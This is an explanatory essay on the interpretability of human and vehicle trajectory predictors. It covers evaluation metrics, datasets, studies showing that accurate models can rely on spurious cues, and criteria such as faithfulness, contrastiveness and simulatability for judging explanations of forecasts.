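# Why accurate trajectory predictors cannot justify their predictions, and attempts to add explanations

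## What does a trajectory predictor do, and what is missing from its output?

A trajectory predictor is a model that takes the recent motion of people or vehicles and forecasts where they will be over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars need these forecasts to keep clear of other road users, and mobile robots need them to move through crowds. *Interpretable Social Anchors for Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Sifringer and Alahi, 2021) also lists designing public infrastructure and analysing evacuations as uses. Researchers once wrote these models by hand, from rules about how people walk. Today they mostly train neural networks, which have lower errors but output only coordinates, often with probabilities, without any reasons for the forecast.

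### From tracks to forecasts

The input is usually a set of tracks. A track lists one agent's positions at fixed intervals, and an agent is anything in the scene that moves: a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car, a basketball player. The agent whose future the model has to forecast is the target agent, and the others are its neighbours. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, write the task as learning the distribution

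$$P\left(X^{i}_{t+1:t+\Delta t} \mid X^{1:n}_{t-h:t}\right)$$

which is the probability of each possible future of agent *i* over the next Δt steps, given the last *h* steps of all *n* agents, the target included. A given person normally turns up in only one scene, so memorising individuals is no help. The model has to learn how anybody's next few seconds depend on their own past and on the people around them.

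Driving models often also receive a map of lanes and crossings. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) caution in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* that researchers train models on clean tracks, while a car's sensors on a real road produce noisy and incomplete ones.

The same past motion can lead to several futures. A car approaching a junction in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either, and a predictor should consider both until the driver signals. Kothari and colleagues point out that a network trained to minimise the squared error of a single prediction ends up forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. At this junction, the average would run between the two roads. Most recent predictors therefore output several candidate trajectories, and many give each one a probability.

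Most predictors follow the same three-step design, which Makansi and colleagues describe. A history encoder turns each agent's track into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). An interaction encoder then computes a vector for each pairing of the target with a neighbour and merges these into one, for instance by averaging them. The decoder uses the target's own vector and the merged one to produce the future positions. Merging makes it harder to tell later which neighbour mattered. If the vectors are averaged, for example, the decoder receives no separate vector for each neighbour.

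*Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early and influential model for predicting how pedestrians move. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates an internal state, here 128 numbers, as it goes. Each person in the scene has their own LSTM, and all the LSTMs share the same weights. At every step, the model lays a grid around the person, adds up the internal states of the people in each cell, and feeds the result into that person's LSTM together with their position. The LSTM then outputs five numbers that describe a bell-shaped distribution over the person's next position: its centre (two numbers), its spread in each direction (two more) and the correlation between the directions. To forecast 4.8 seconds ahead, the model repeats this for twelve steps, each time treating its last prediction as an observed position.

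### How researchers score a forecast

Scoring compares the predicted positions with the target's actual positions. Suppose a forecast covers three steps and misses by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of the three misses, 0.4 m. The final displacement error (FDE) is the miss at the last step, 0.6 m.

When a model predicts several candidates, usually only the best one is scored. If the example had a second candidate with misses of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 m, that candidate's ADE would be 0.9 m, but the minimum ADE (minADE) would still be 0.4 m and the minimum FDE (minFDE) would still be 0.6 m. The worse candidate does not change either score, even if the model rated it far more likely. Pedestrian studies commonly use twenty candidates, as in the evaluation of *GEAR* (2026).

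Makansi and colleagues call the minimum measures biased for this reason. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) acknowledges that best-of-many scoring favours models with many different outputs, but still uses it for comparison. The effect can reverse a ranking. In Kothari and colleagues' tests on real pedestrians, a version of Social LSTM that makes a single forecast had an ADE of 0.57 m. Social GAN, a network that generates varied samples, did worse at 0.66 m, but scored 0.51 m when only the best of three samples counted.

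Two other measures use the probabilities. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If it gave the true outcome a probability of 0.5, the NLL is about 0.7; at 0.05 it is about 3. For continuous positions the model outputs a probability density, which can exceed 1, so good models sometimes have a negative NLL. The second measure, which *DONUT* (2025) reports for driving data, adds a penalty of (1 − π)² to minFDE, where π is the probability the model gave the best candidate. If the good candidate in the example had a π of 0.1, its score would rise from 0.6 to 1.41.

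All these formulas use predicted and true positions, and some also use probabilities. None has a term for the neighbours, the map or anything else that might have been the reason for the forecast.

### The main datasets

- **ETH-UCY** holds 1,536 pedestrians in five scenes, by Makansi and colleagues' count; the usual test shows a model 3.2 seconds and asks for the next 4.8.
- **Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD)** covers more than 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, skaters and cars on a university campus. *Encore* (2026) reports its errors there in pixels, so they do not compare with errors in metres.
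- **TrajNet++** has around 200,000 pedestrian scenes, which its makers chose because the target interacts with others.
- **SportVU** and related NBA data track basketball players and the ball.
- **nuScenes** consists of about 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with detailed maps.
- **Argoverse 2** has 250,000 driving scenes of 11 seconds; *DONUT* takes in the first five seconds and outputs six candidates for the last six.
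- **Waymo Open Motion Dataset** is harder in this respect: *TrajFlow* (2025) gets one second of history and must produce six candidates of eight seconds.
- **INTERACTION** concentrates on motorway ramps, roundabouts and intersections, with one second of past and three of future, according to *ILNet* (2025).

The pedestrian datasets ETH and UCY date from 2009 and 2007, but *GEAR* and *Encore* both still use them, along with SDD and the basketball data.

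### From hand-written rules to networks

The best-known hand-written model treats a pedestrian roughly like a particle. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, add up a pull towards the destination, a push away from other pedestrians, a push away from walls, and an attraction to things like friends or shop windows. The sum gives the change in the walker's preferred velocity. Each term has a formula and each constant a meaning. The pull towards the destination, for example, is

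$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(v^{0}\vec{e} - \vec{v}\right)$$

where $v^0$ is the speed the person would like to walk at, $\vec{e}$ the direction they want to go, $\vec{v}$ their present velocity and τ the time they take to adjust. In the simulations the desired speed averages 1.34 metres per second and τ is half a second, so an average walker who has just been standing still accelerates at about 2.7 m/s². Anyone outside a 200-degree field of view counts half. From rules as plain as these, and without even switching on the attraction term, the simulated crowds sorted themselves into lanes.

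If one of these simulated pedestrians swerves, a researcher can print the force terms for that moment and see, for example, that the push from one oncoming walker outweighed the rest. The terms fully explain why the model produced the swerve, but they may not explain why a real person would swerve. Helbing and Molnár claim only that pedestrians move *as if* forces acted on them.

Discrete choice models are readable in a similar way. *Discrete choice models of pedestrian walking behavior* (Antonini, Bierlaire and Weber, 2006) divides the space around a walker into a set of options and predicts which one the walker will choose for the next step. *Specification, estimation and validation of a pedestrian walking behavior model* (Robin, Antonini and colleagues, 2009) gives such a model separate parts for following a leader and avoiding a collision. It fits the model to pedestrians tracked by hand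 in video and checks it on data from controlled experiments in Delft.

Alahi and colleagues had two objections to hand-written functions. They capture simple attraction and repulsion but may fail in more complex crowds, and they deal with people who are already close, without anticipating encounters further off. Social LSTM was meant to learn both from data. Averaged over the five ETH and UCY sets, it compared with the alternatives like this:

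| Model | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Social force | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| LSTM without neighbours | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Social LSTM | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The network improves ADE by about 30% over social force but does not improve FDE. On ETH, one of the five sets, the hand-written social force model was clearly better on both measures, with an ADE of 0.41 against the network's 0.50 and an FDE of 0.59 against 1.07. Alahi and colleagues attribute this to the sparser crowds there, where a person's destination matters more than the people nearby. The original evidence was therefore more mixed than the later summary that networks outperformed their predecessors.

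The field adopted neural networks anyway. Kothari and colleagues, writing five years later, call them the default choice for predicting human trajectories, and *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) describes learning-based methods, from recurrent networks to transformers, as dominant. Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand (2025), in *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction*, describe a similar shift away from probabilistic graphical models, another readable method. These models represent explicitly how each variable depends on the others, which makes them highly explainable by construction, but they lost popularity to machine learning methods that predict much better.

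Social LSTM lacks a quantity that stands for "the push from this neighbour" or "the wish to keep going straight". It has 128 numbers per person, and training determines what they encode without labelling them.

### The missing rationale

Kothari and colleagues started their 2021 paper from the problem that current networks "are unable to provide a rationale behind their accurate predictions". A rationale is a reason given for a particular prediction, whether in words, rules or scores. They wanted rationales that use the concepts people apply to walking, such as slowing down behind a leader or turning to avoid a collision, and considered these essential in safety-critical applications. They proposed a hybrid in which hand-written rules and a network choose the next movement together.

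A trajectory predictor takes a map and some tracks and outputs a set of possible paths on the same map, with probabilities. A person can read both the input and the output, but Okanovic and colleagues warn that the model itself may still be a black box. The probabilities explain little. A forecast of 70% left and 30% straight on ranks the two futures but doesn't show whether the 70% came from the car's speed, the lane marking, a gap in the traffic or some quirk of the training data.

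The 2016 paper shows how easily a reader supplies the missing reason. Alahi and colleagues illustrate their model with pictures of four pedestrians at six moments, with captions such as "3 will turn to avoid 1". The model's output was a heat map of likely positions. The researchers added the words "to avoid" based on what a person in that spot would be doing. They may well have been right about the model too, but a picture of a path bending away from somebody cannot confirm this, because the same bend could follow from the way person 3 was already moving.

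### Forecasting others and planning one's own path

In a self-driving car, the planner receives the forecasts and outputs the path the car should take. According to Abdel Madjid and colleagues, the planner usually uses the predicted trajectories to rule out paths that could end in a collision, then selects a safe one. Waymo keeps perception, prediction and planning separate so that its engineers can test each component on its own. Other designs use a single model to turn camera images into a path for the car, and some of these, the vision-language-action models (VLAs), also write text about the scene in the process.

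Research on explanations in words groups planners with trajectory predictors, although strictly they are different. *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods that produce reasoning along with a trajectory. It puts GPT-Driver, which plans its own vehicle's motion, in the same table as LC-LLM, which forecasts lane changes, and CoT-Drive, another forecaster. The grouping makes some sense because both kinds of model turn a scene into a sequence of future positions, and when either kind also outputs an explanation, that explanation may have played no part in producing the positions.

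Planners and forecasters differ, though, in whose decisions their explanations concern. When a planner outputs "slowing down for the pedestrian", the explanation concerns the model's own decision and is correct if the pedestrian led to it. A forecaster's explanation concerns someone else's decision, so it can be wrong about why the model made the forecast or about why the person acted. Suppose a model forecasts that a cyclist will swerve left and gives the explanation that she is avoiding a parked van. The network may have extrapolated a drift already present in her track without using the van, and she may be swerving because of a pothole. Evidence from planners is relevant to the first kind of error but much less relevant to the second.

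## Why is a small error no proof of good reasons?

A predictor can correctly forecast that a cyclist will swerve using only the drift in her track. ADE, FDE and NLL only compare outputs with what happened, and many different rules for getting from inputs to outputs give the same outputs on a given set of recordings. These rules all get the same score, even though some of them rely on the wrong cues. A model that forecasts thousands of people to within half a metre may therefore not have picked up why people move as they do.

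### Two predictors with the same score

In a hypothetical set of recordings, pedestrians walk towards a kerb. When a car is approaching, they have always begun to slow down before the forecast starts. When there is no car, they never slow down. Predictor A has learned that people slow down for approaching cars. Predictor B ignores cars and has learned that people who are slowing down keep slowing down.

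In one recording, a pedestrian slowed from 1.4 to 1.2 to 1.0 metres per second over the last three seconds as a car approached. Both predictors reduce her speed by another 0.2 m/s each second, which puts her 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8 metres further on after one, two and three seconds. Because their predictions are the same, their errors are identical whatever she did next, as they are on every other recording in the set.

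Removing the car while leaving her track unchanged removes Predictor A's basis for slowing her down, so it predicts that she will continue at 1.0 m/s and travel 3.0 metres in three seconds. Predictor B still predicts 1.8 metres.

The same thing in symbols: let *c* be 1 if a car is approaching and 0 if not, let *s* be 1 if the pedestrian is already slowing and 0 if not, and let the predicted loss of speed per second be

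$$\Delta v = a\,c + b\,s$$

In these recordings *c* always equals *s*, so only the sum *a* + *b* affects the forecasts, and the recordings can determine that sum but not *a* and *b* separately. Predictor A has *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0, and predictor B has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.2. Setting both to 0.1 fits just as well. So does *a* = 0.5 with *b* = −0.3, a model that would predict the pedestrian speeding up if the car vanished.

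The opposite case, in which a car is approaching and the pedestrian has not slowed yet, matters more for a self-driving car. Predictor A forecasts that she will slow down, and B forecasts that she will keep walking at 1.4 m/s. If she is looking at her phone, A's forecast is dangerous, even though most people would say that A has the better reason.

Real recordings are less tidy, and some will separate A from B, but an average can easily hide the difference. If one recording in a hundred separates the two, and B's ADE is one metre worse on it, B's overall ADE rises by one centimetre, which is the last digit in most published tables.

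D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the general version. Training looks for a predictor *f* with a low expected error

$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

where *P* is the distribution that the data come from and ℓ is the error on one example. They call the procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same low value. Which one comes out then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. They retrained models for images, medical scans, text and health records while varying only choices of this kind. The copies had equivalent test scores but came apart on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. Trajectory predictors were not among the models, but researchers train them in the same way,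 by minimising an average error on recordings.

A model with bad reasons can even score better than one with good reasons. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in that dataset, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. In *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space*, Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2021) warn that a vehicle trajectory predictor may likewise be accurate enough on the available data while the basis for its decisions is badly wrong, and that testing alone is unlikely to find the fault.

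Testing a predictor in new surroundings helps, but a small error there doesn't prove that its predictions rest on good reasons either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that perform alike on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. It concludes that a good result on unfamiliar data can also be an accident.

So far this is only an argument about what scores can rule out. Whether actual predictors have bad reasons is a matter for experiments.

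### What older pedestrian models turned out to use

The first embarrassing result came from a model with almost no content. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, took each pedestrian's last observed step and repeated it twelve times. This constant-velocity model needs no training and uses no neighbours, no map and no past beyond the last two positions. For comparison with networks that output twenty samples, they made a second version that varies the walking direction at random, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. Averaged over the five ETH and UCY scenes, the errors in metres were:

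| Model | Forecasts scored | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | single | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| RED (recurrent network) | single | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| SR-LSTM (uses neighbours) | single | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Constant velocity, random direction | best of 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Social GAN | best of 20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| SoPhie (uses neighbours and images) | best of 20 | 0.54 | 1.15 |

A low error does not show that a forecast is based on good reasons. Constant velocity has the lowest error in this table, yet it bases every forecast only on how the person was moving 0.4 seconds ago.

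The averages don't show that Social GAN beat the randomised version in three of the five scenes and clearly lost to it in the other two, including Hotel. The comparison leaves out Social LSTM, so there is no figure here to compare with its published ADE of 0.27 m.

Hotel also showed that a network's predictions can rest on a bad reason. A simple feed-forward network, trained on the other four scenes, had an ADE of 1.59 m there, against 0.27 m for constant velocity. In the dataset's coordinates, most people walk vertically in Hotel but horizontally in the other scenes, and the network had learned the usual direction of travel from its training scenes. When Schöller and colleagues gave it relative movements instead of absolute positions and rotated the training tracks at random, its error at Hotel fell to 0.30 m. They had held back a tenth of the training material to detect overfitting but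 found none, because that tenth came from the same four scenes, where the learned direction helped prediction.

Schöller and colleagues also gave networks the true future positions of the twelve nearest neighbours, which no real predictor could have, but this didn't help. The feed-forward network's ADE was 0.44 m with this information and 0.42 m without any neighbours, and one of its forecasts ran into people who were standing still, even though its input included their positions. They concluded that interactions are either too hard to predict or too rarely important to affect the average. If the second is right, learning correct reasons about neighbours would do very little to lower a network's average error on these datasets.

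This ranking is no longer current, and it covers only pedestrians. Schöller and colleagues expected that vehicles might be more predictable from one another because they move in more structured surroundings. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a robotics paper, still uses the baseline for pedestrians on straight paths.

Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) challenged the claim that networks had learned to avoid collisions. In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, they searched for small shifts in the target's observed track that would make a predictor forecast a collision, meaning two people less than 20 cm apart. They let no observed point move more than 20 cm, and the successful shifts averaged 3 to 11 cm. Across six predictors, the share of scenes with a forecast collision rose from 7–16% to 59–90%.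 If a network bends paths because people avoid each other, it should still do so after shifts this small.

The hand-written social force model had no collisions before the attack and a collision rate of at most 1.3% after it. The comparison somewhat favors this model, because the researchers tested it only on shifts they had computed to attack the networks.

The collision rates also describe a worst case. On one of the networks, D-Pool, random noise of about 20 cm raised collisions from 7.3% to 17.6% of scenes, while the deliberate search raised them to 88%. The networks had learned something about other people. In a scene where the attack had previously caused a collision, it failed once the search treated the neighbours' forecasts as fixed, because those forecasts actually moved out of the way. Saadatnejad and colleagues take this to mean that the models have a limited social understanding.

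To try to fix this, they trained D-Pool further on attacked examples. Under a milder attack, limited to 3 cm, the share of scenes with forecast collisions fell from 37.3% to 14.7%. Collisions also became slightly less frequent in unaltered scenes. But ADE rose from 0.57 to 0.60 m, so anyone choosing between the two versions by ADE would have picked the original, which forecasts more collisions.

### Deleting cars that should not matter

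Once the car is removed from the invented example, nobody knows what the pedestrian would have done. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset by deleting only road users who human labellers judged had made no difference to the target's path. The recorded path is therefore still the right answer for the edited scene, and a predictor with good reasons should forecast it as before.

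The target in this work is the recording car itself, because the labellers had camera images only from its viewpoint. The results are therefore partly evidence about planning. However, the models are ordinary trajectory predictors, and the researchers trained three of the six versions on other agents as well.

Five people labelled each scene by watching a 20-second segment in a three-dimensional viewer. They marked every agent (car, cyclist or pedestrian) whose presence would change a human driver's behaviour in any way, including because of what it might do next. They were told to mark an agent if in doubt. They did not have to trace indirect influence, so in a queue of five cars only the one directly ahead counted. Roelofs and colleagues then treated an agent as causal if at least one of the five people had marked it, so that the unmarked agents would be as safe to delete as possible.

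On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were causal. They were closer to the car than agents in general (28 metres versus 49), and cyclists were more likely to be causal than vehicles or pedestrians. Most of the causal agents had votes from all five labellers, but 24% had only one vote.

The researchers made four edited versions of the dataset, removing in turn:

- all non-causal agents;
- a random selection of non-causal agents, as many as the scene had causal ones;
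- all static agents, such as parked cars, whether causal or not;
- all causal agents, as a check that the models react when they should.

Each model output six candidate trajectories, and the score was minADE, averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds. With all non-causal agents gone, four of the versions compare like this, in metres:

| Model | minADE before | minADE after | Mean absolute change per scene | Change relative to original |
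|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| MultiPath++, trained on all agents | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |

MultiPath++'s average error rose by less than two centimetres because increases in some scenes nearly cancelled out decreases in others. The average absolute change was 14 centimetres per scene, a figure raised by the largest changes. In most scenes the error changed by 10 centimetres or less, but in a long tail of scenes it changed by more than a metre, and in a few by as much as 8 metres. In one scene, the model no longer predicted the right turn that the car actually made. In another, some of the predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road.

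Deleting irrelevant agents reduced MultiPath++'s error in 43% of scenes, and deleting relevant ones reduced it in 42.7%. These figures are weak evidence because most changes were tiny, and a tiny change may well bring the best of six candidates closer to the true path about as often as it pushes it away. Some of the large improvements are more informative. In one scene, Scene Transformer predicted the option of driving straight on only after the non-causal agents were deleted, including one directly in front of the car.

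Roelofs and colleagues consider whether these results show bad reasons or just unfamiliar scenes. Roads with so few agents may be rare in the training data, and the models reacted more strongly the more agents were removed. When the number of deletions was equal, removing causal agents changed the error by 0.145 m on average across the models, and removing non-causal ones changed it by only 0.051 m, so the predictors responded more to the agents that mattered. However, some forecasts in the emptied scenes broke the rules of the road, even though the models still had a detailed map. The researchers suspect that the networks had partly been inferring where the road was from the stationary and moving cars on it, which fails when those cars are removed.

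Error and relative sensitivity did fall together when the researchers trained one model on more data. Its minADE fell from 1.222 m with a tenth of the data to 0.900 m with all of it, and the relative change fell from 37% to 25%. Across different designs, though, the researchers found no clear relationship between the two. In the table, the model with by far the largest error has the smallest relative change.

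*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) used the same labels on two other predictors, MTR and EDA. Removing the non-causal agents changed the error by 12.7% and 17.0%, and removing the causal ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. These two predictors distinguish the groups much more sharply than the 2022 models did, but they still react to agents that should make no difference. The paper also found that retrained copies of one model differed in which neighbours helped.

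### Is well-tested accuracy enough?

Many people would answer that a forecast only has to be right. The debate is most developed in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus. The accuracy-first side points out that doctors prescribe metformin and many antidepressants because trials have shown that they work, even though doctors don't fully know how. It also argues that choosing an interpretable but less accurate model harms the patients whom the more accurate one would have diagnosed correctly. The same argument applies to roads, where a pedestrian gains nothing from an interpretable model if it misjudges her path more often.

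This argument is good as long as conditions stay as they were in the tests, and the evidence above supports it more than one might expect. Roelofs and colleagues measured minADE on edited scenes and found that the models depended on irrelevant cars. They didn't need an explanation from any model. A defender of accuracy can therefore ask for more tests of this kind.

It is hard to know which tests to run. Schöller and colleagues could detect the learned walking direction because pedestrians in one of their five scenes happened to walk the other way. The CausalAgents experiment used five labellers per scene and checked a single type of error. D'Amour and colleagues sensibly recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour an application requires, but someone must first identify those behaviours.

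The comparison with drugs gets weaker when conditions shift. Critics in Blackman and Veerapen's review note that a drug's measured effect is often assumed to carry over from the trial to ordinary practice, while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. Their example is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed specialists in development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that the problem lies in the training data, which developers can disclose, and that an explanation does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. They are right about explanations, but disclosure has limits too. A user would have learned from it that Hotel was not among the training scenes, but not that the direction of walking would be the problem.

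A planner that acts on forecasts also creates conditions that the recordings don't contain. Suppose that in all the recordings, drivers braked for pedestrians near the kerb, who then crossed. A predictor may learn that pedestrians near the kerb cross. To decide whether to drive on without braking, the planner needs a forecast of what the pedestrian would do if the car didn't brake. A low error on the recordings is no evidence that this forecast is right, because the drivers braked in all of them.

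Another objection is that critics of opaque models apply a double standard. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that human decisions are much less transparent than people assume. They say that we accept a person's account of what they believed and wanted without asking how their brain reached the decision, and that algorithms should not have to meet a higher standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces this argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. The first premise has some force when applied to driving, since an experienced driver often can't say how she knew that a car was about to pull out.

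The second premise is weaker, because people want explanations for more than one purpose. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) give the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. To prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Saying that the stability system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down would be accurate but of no use for that purpose. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than rewire a brain, so they bear more responsibility for how it works. They treat the stricter standard as a default that other considerations can override, such as the loss of a powerful but opaque tool.

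*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* argues that a radiography machine is a better comparison for medical AI than a drug is. Only specialists may operate such a machine, because it can fail in ways that its users have to control.

The predicted right turn in the middle of a straight road is a failure of this sort. Roelofs and colleagues offer four hypotheses for why models went wrong in the emptied scenes: overfitting to accidental patterns, too few sparse scenes in training, reliance on other cars instead of the map, and a training objective that lets the model ignore some manoeuvres altogether. Each would need a different fix. For example, stopping training earlier might reduce overfitting but wouldn't correct a bad objective. The measured error is the same whichever hypothesis is true, so an engineer who has only that number has to guess which fix to try.

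## What would make an explanation of a prediction usable, and for whom?

People may need different explanations of a prediction, even in the same scene. An engineer who sees a failed forecast wants to know what to repair. A passenger wants to know why the car just braked, and an accident investigator may want both answers a month later.

A self-driving car is going straight through a junction on a road with right-hand traffic. An oncoming car has slowed from 12 to 5 metres per second and could turn left across its path. The predictor gives a probability of 0.7 that the oncoming car will turn at once and 0.3 that it will wait. The planner brakes hard. The oncoming car waits after all, and a van hits the self-driving car from behind.

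### Causes, justifications and descriptions

People use "explanation" for three kinds of statement about that 0.7. The first states a cause, such as "The network favoured the turn because the oncoming car was still rolling, and would have favoured waiting if the car had been coming to a stop." An engineer can check whether this is true of the network by editing the track. The second is a justification, such as "Drivers who keep rolling in the middle of a junction usually go." This is a claim about drivers, and it may be an excellent reason to believe the forecast even if the network never used it. The third is a description, such as "The model forecasts a left turn in front of us," which only puts a list of coordinates into words.

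*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) makes the same distinction between the first two, in which a justification gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how it was made. Descriptions can also be useful. *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Modal Motion Prediction* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2022) proposes an extra layer that groups a predictor's candidate trajectories into high-level behaviours. This makes the output easier for a person to read but doesn't give a reason for it.

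People can easily mistake a description of a model's behaviour for the cause of that behaviour. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the tool's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. The same problem arises with the two predictors at the kerb, where the rule "pedestrians slow down for approaching cars" reproduces every forecast that Predictor B makes on those recordings, although B ignores cars.

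An explanation can correctly identify what caused a prediction and still be a poor justification for it. The network that Schöller and colleagues tested on the Hotel scene had learned which way people usually walk in the other scenes. "Most people in the training data walked this way" would have correctly explained its forecasts, but it would also have given the engineer a good reason not to believe them.

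### What an explanation has to pass

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings can only measure plausibility, because a person who already knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

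Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. One common method, erasure, removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. If removing the last second of the oncoming car's track lowers the probability of a turn from 0.7 to 0.35, the network depended on that second. If removing a parked car that the explanation ranks last also halves the probability, the explanation is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each input contributes independently. A network might infer the turn equally well from either the car's angle or its indicator. Deleting just one would leave the probability at 0.7, and the test would wrongly suggest that the network used neither.

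They also think that strict faithfulness is almost unattainable, since any explanation simplifies the model and some input will expose the difference between the two. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. A method for explaining a trajectory predictor could, for example, be faithful enough at junctions but unreliable at roundabouts.

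An explanation should also answer the question the person has in mind. Miller reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and concluded that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper that draws on Miller's review, adds that such a question can be easier to answer, because the explainer only has to find the difference between the two cases. Miller also concluded that people expect one or two causes, not all of them, and find statistics unsatisfying unless a cause comes with them.

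A predictor with several candidates supplies the alternatives itself. Many networks compute a score *z* for each candidate and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{z}$. For the two candidates at the junction,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{turn}}}{\pi_{\text{wait}}} = z_{\text{turn}} - z_{\text{wait}}$$

so the difference here is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. Drivers slow down whether they are about to turn or about to wait, so "because it slowed down" may explain why the network ruled out driving straight on at full speed, but it doesn't explain why it preferred turning to waiting. "Because it was still rolling" might.

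*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns against confusing contrastive explanations, which address why a model gave one output rather than another, with counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change in the input that would lead to a different output. The two are nearly the same when there are only two possible outputs, but they can differ when there are six candidate trajectories, because the smallest change may lead to a candidate that nobody asked about.

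Irrelevant changes to the input should not change the explanation. If sensor noise moves the oncoming car's track by two centimetres and the forecast stays at 0.7, the reasons should stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this check is better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones, because confirming one would take a huge number of inputs. The check can also penalise a faithful explanation. Saadatnejad and colleagues found networks whose forecasts changed completely after shifts of a few centimetres, and a faithful explanation of such a network has to change just as abruptly.

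The most demanding test of an explanation, which researchers call simulatability, is whether it lets someone predict what the model would do in a different scene. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people predict a model's outputs first without its explanations and then with them, and measures how much the explanations help by how much the predictions improve. For road scenes, the test only works with unusual changes, because anyone who drives can guess most ordinary forecasts without an explanation. For example, if the car is removed from the scene, a reader who believes it was the reason Predictor B forecast that the pedestrian would slow down will wrongly expect that forecast to change.

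Tests with people are slow, so researchers have begun to replace them with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation. If a language model can work out the forecast from the scene alone, its success is not evidence that the explanation helped.

### Readable models or explanations after the fact

Rudin would avoid most of this testing by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Most explanations, as she uses the word, are second models that imitate the original model. They cannot be completely faithful, because then they would equal the original and nobody would need the original. If an imitation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Developers also have two models to debug.

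This argument is strong against imitations of a whole model, but it doesn't cover narrower statements. "The forecast changes to waiting if the oncoming car stops" can be exactly true of a network while leaving out nearly everything else about it. Rudin separately objects to explanations that leave out too much. She shows two heat maps of the areas in a dog photograph that influenced a network, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. A map that marks the oncoming car as important has the same weakness, because the car matters to predictions of both turning and waiting.

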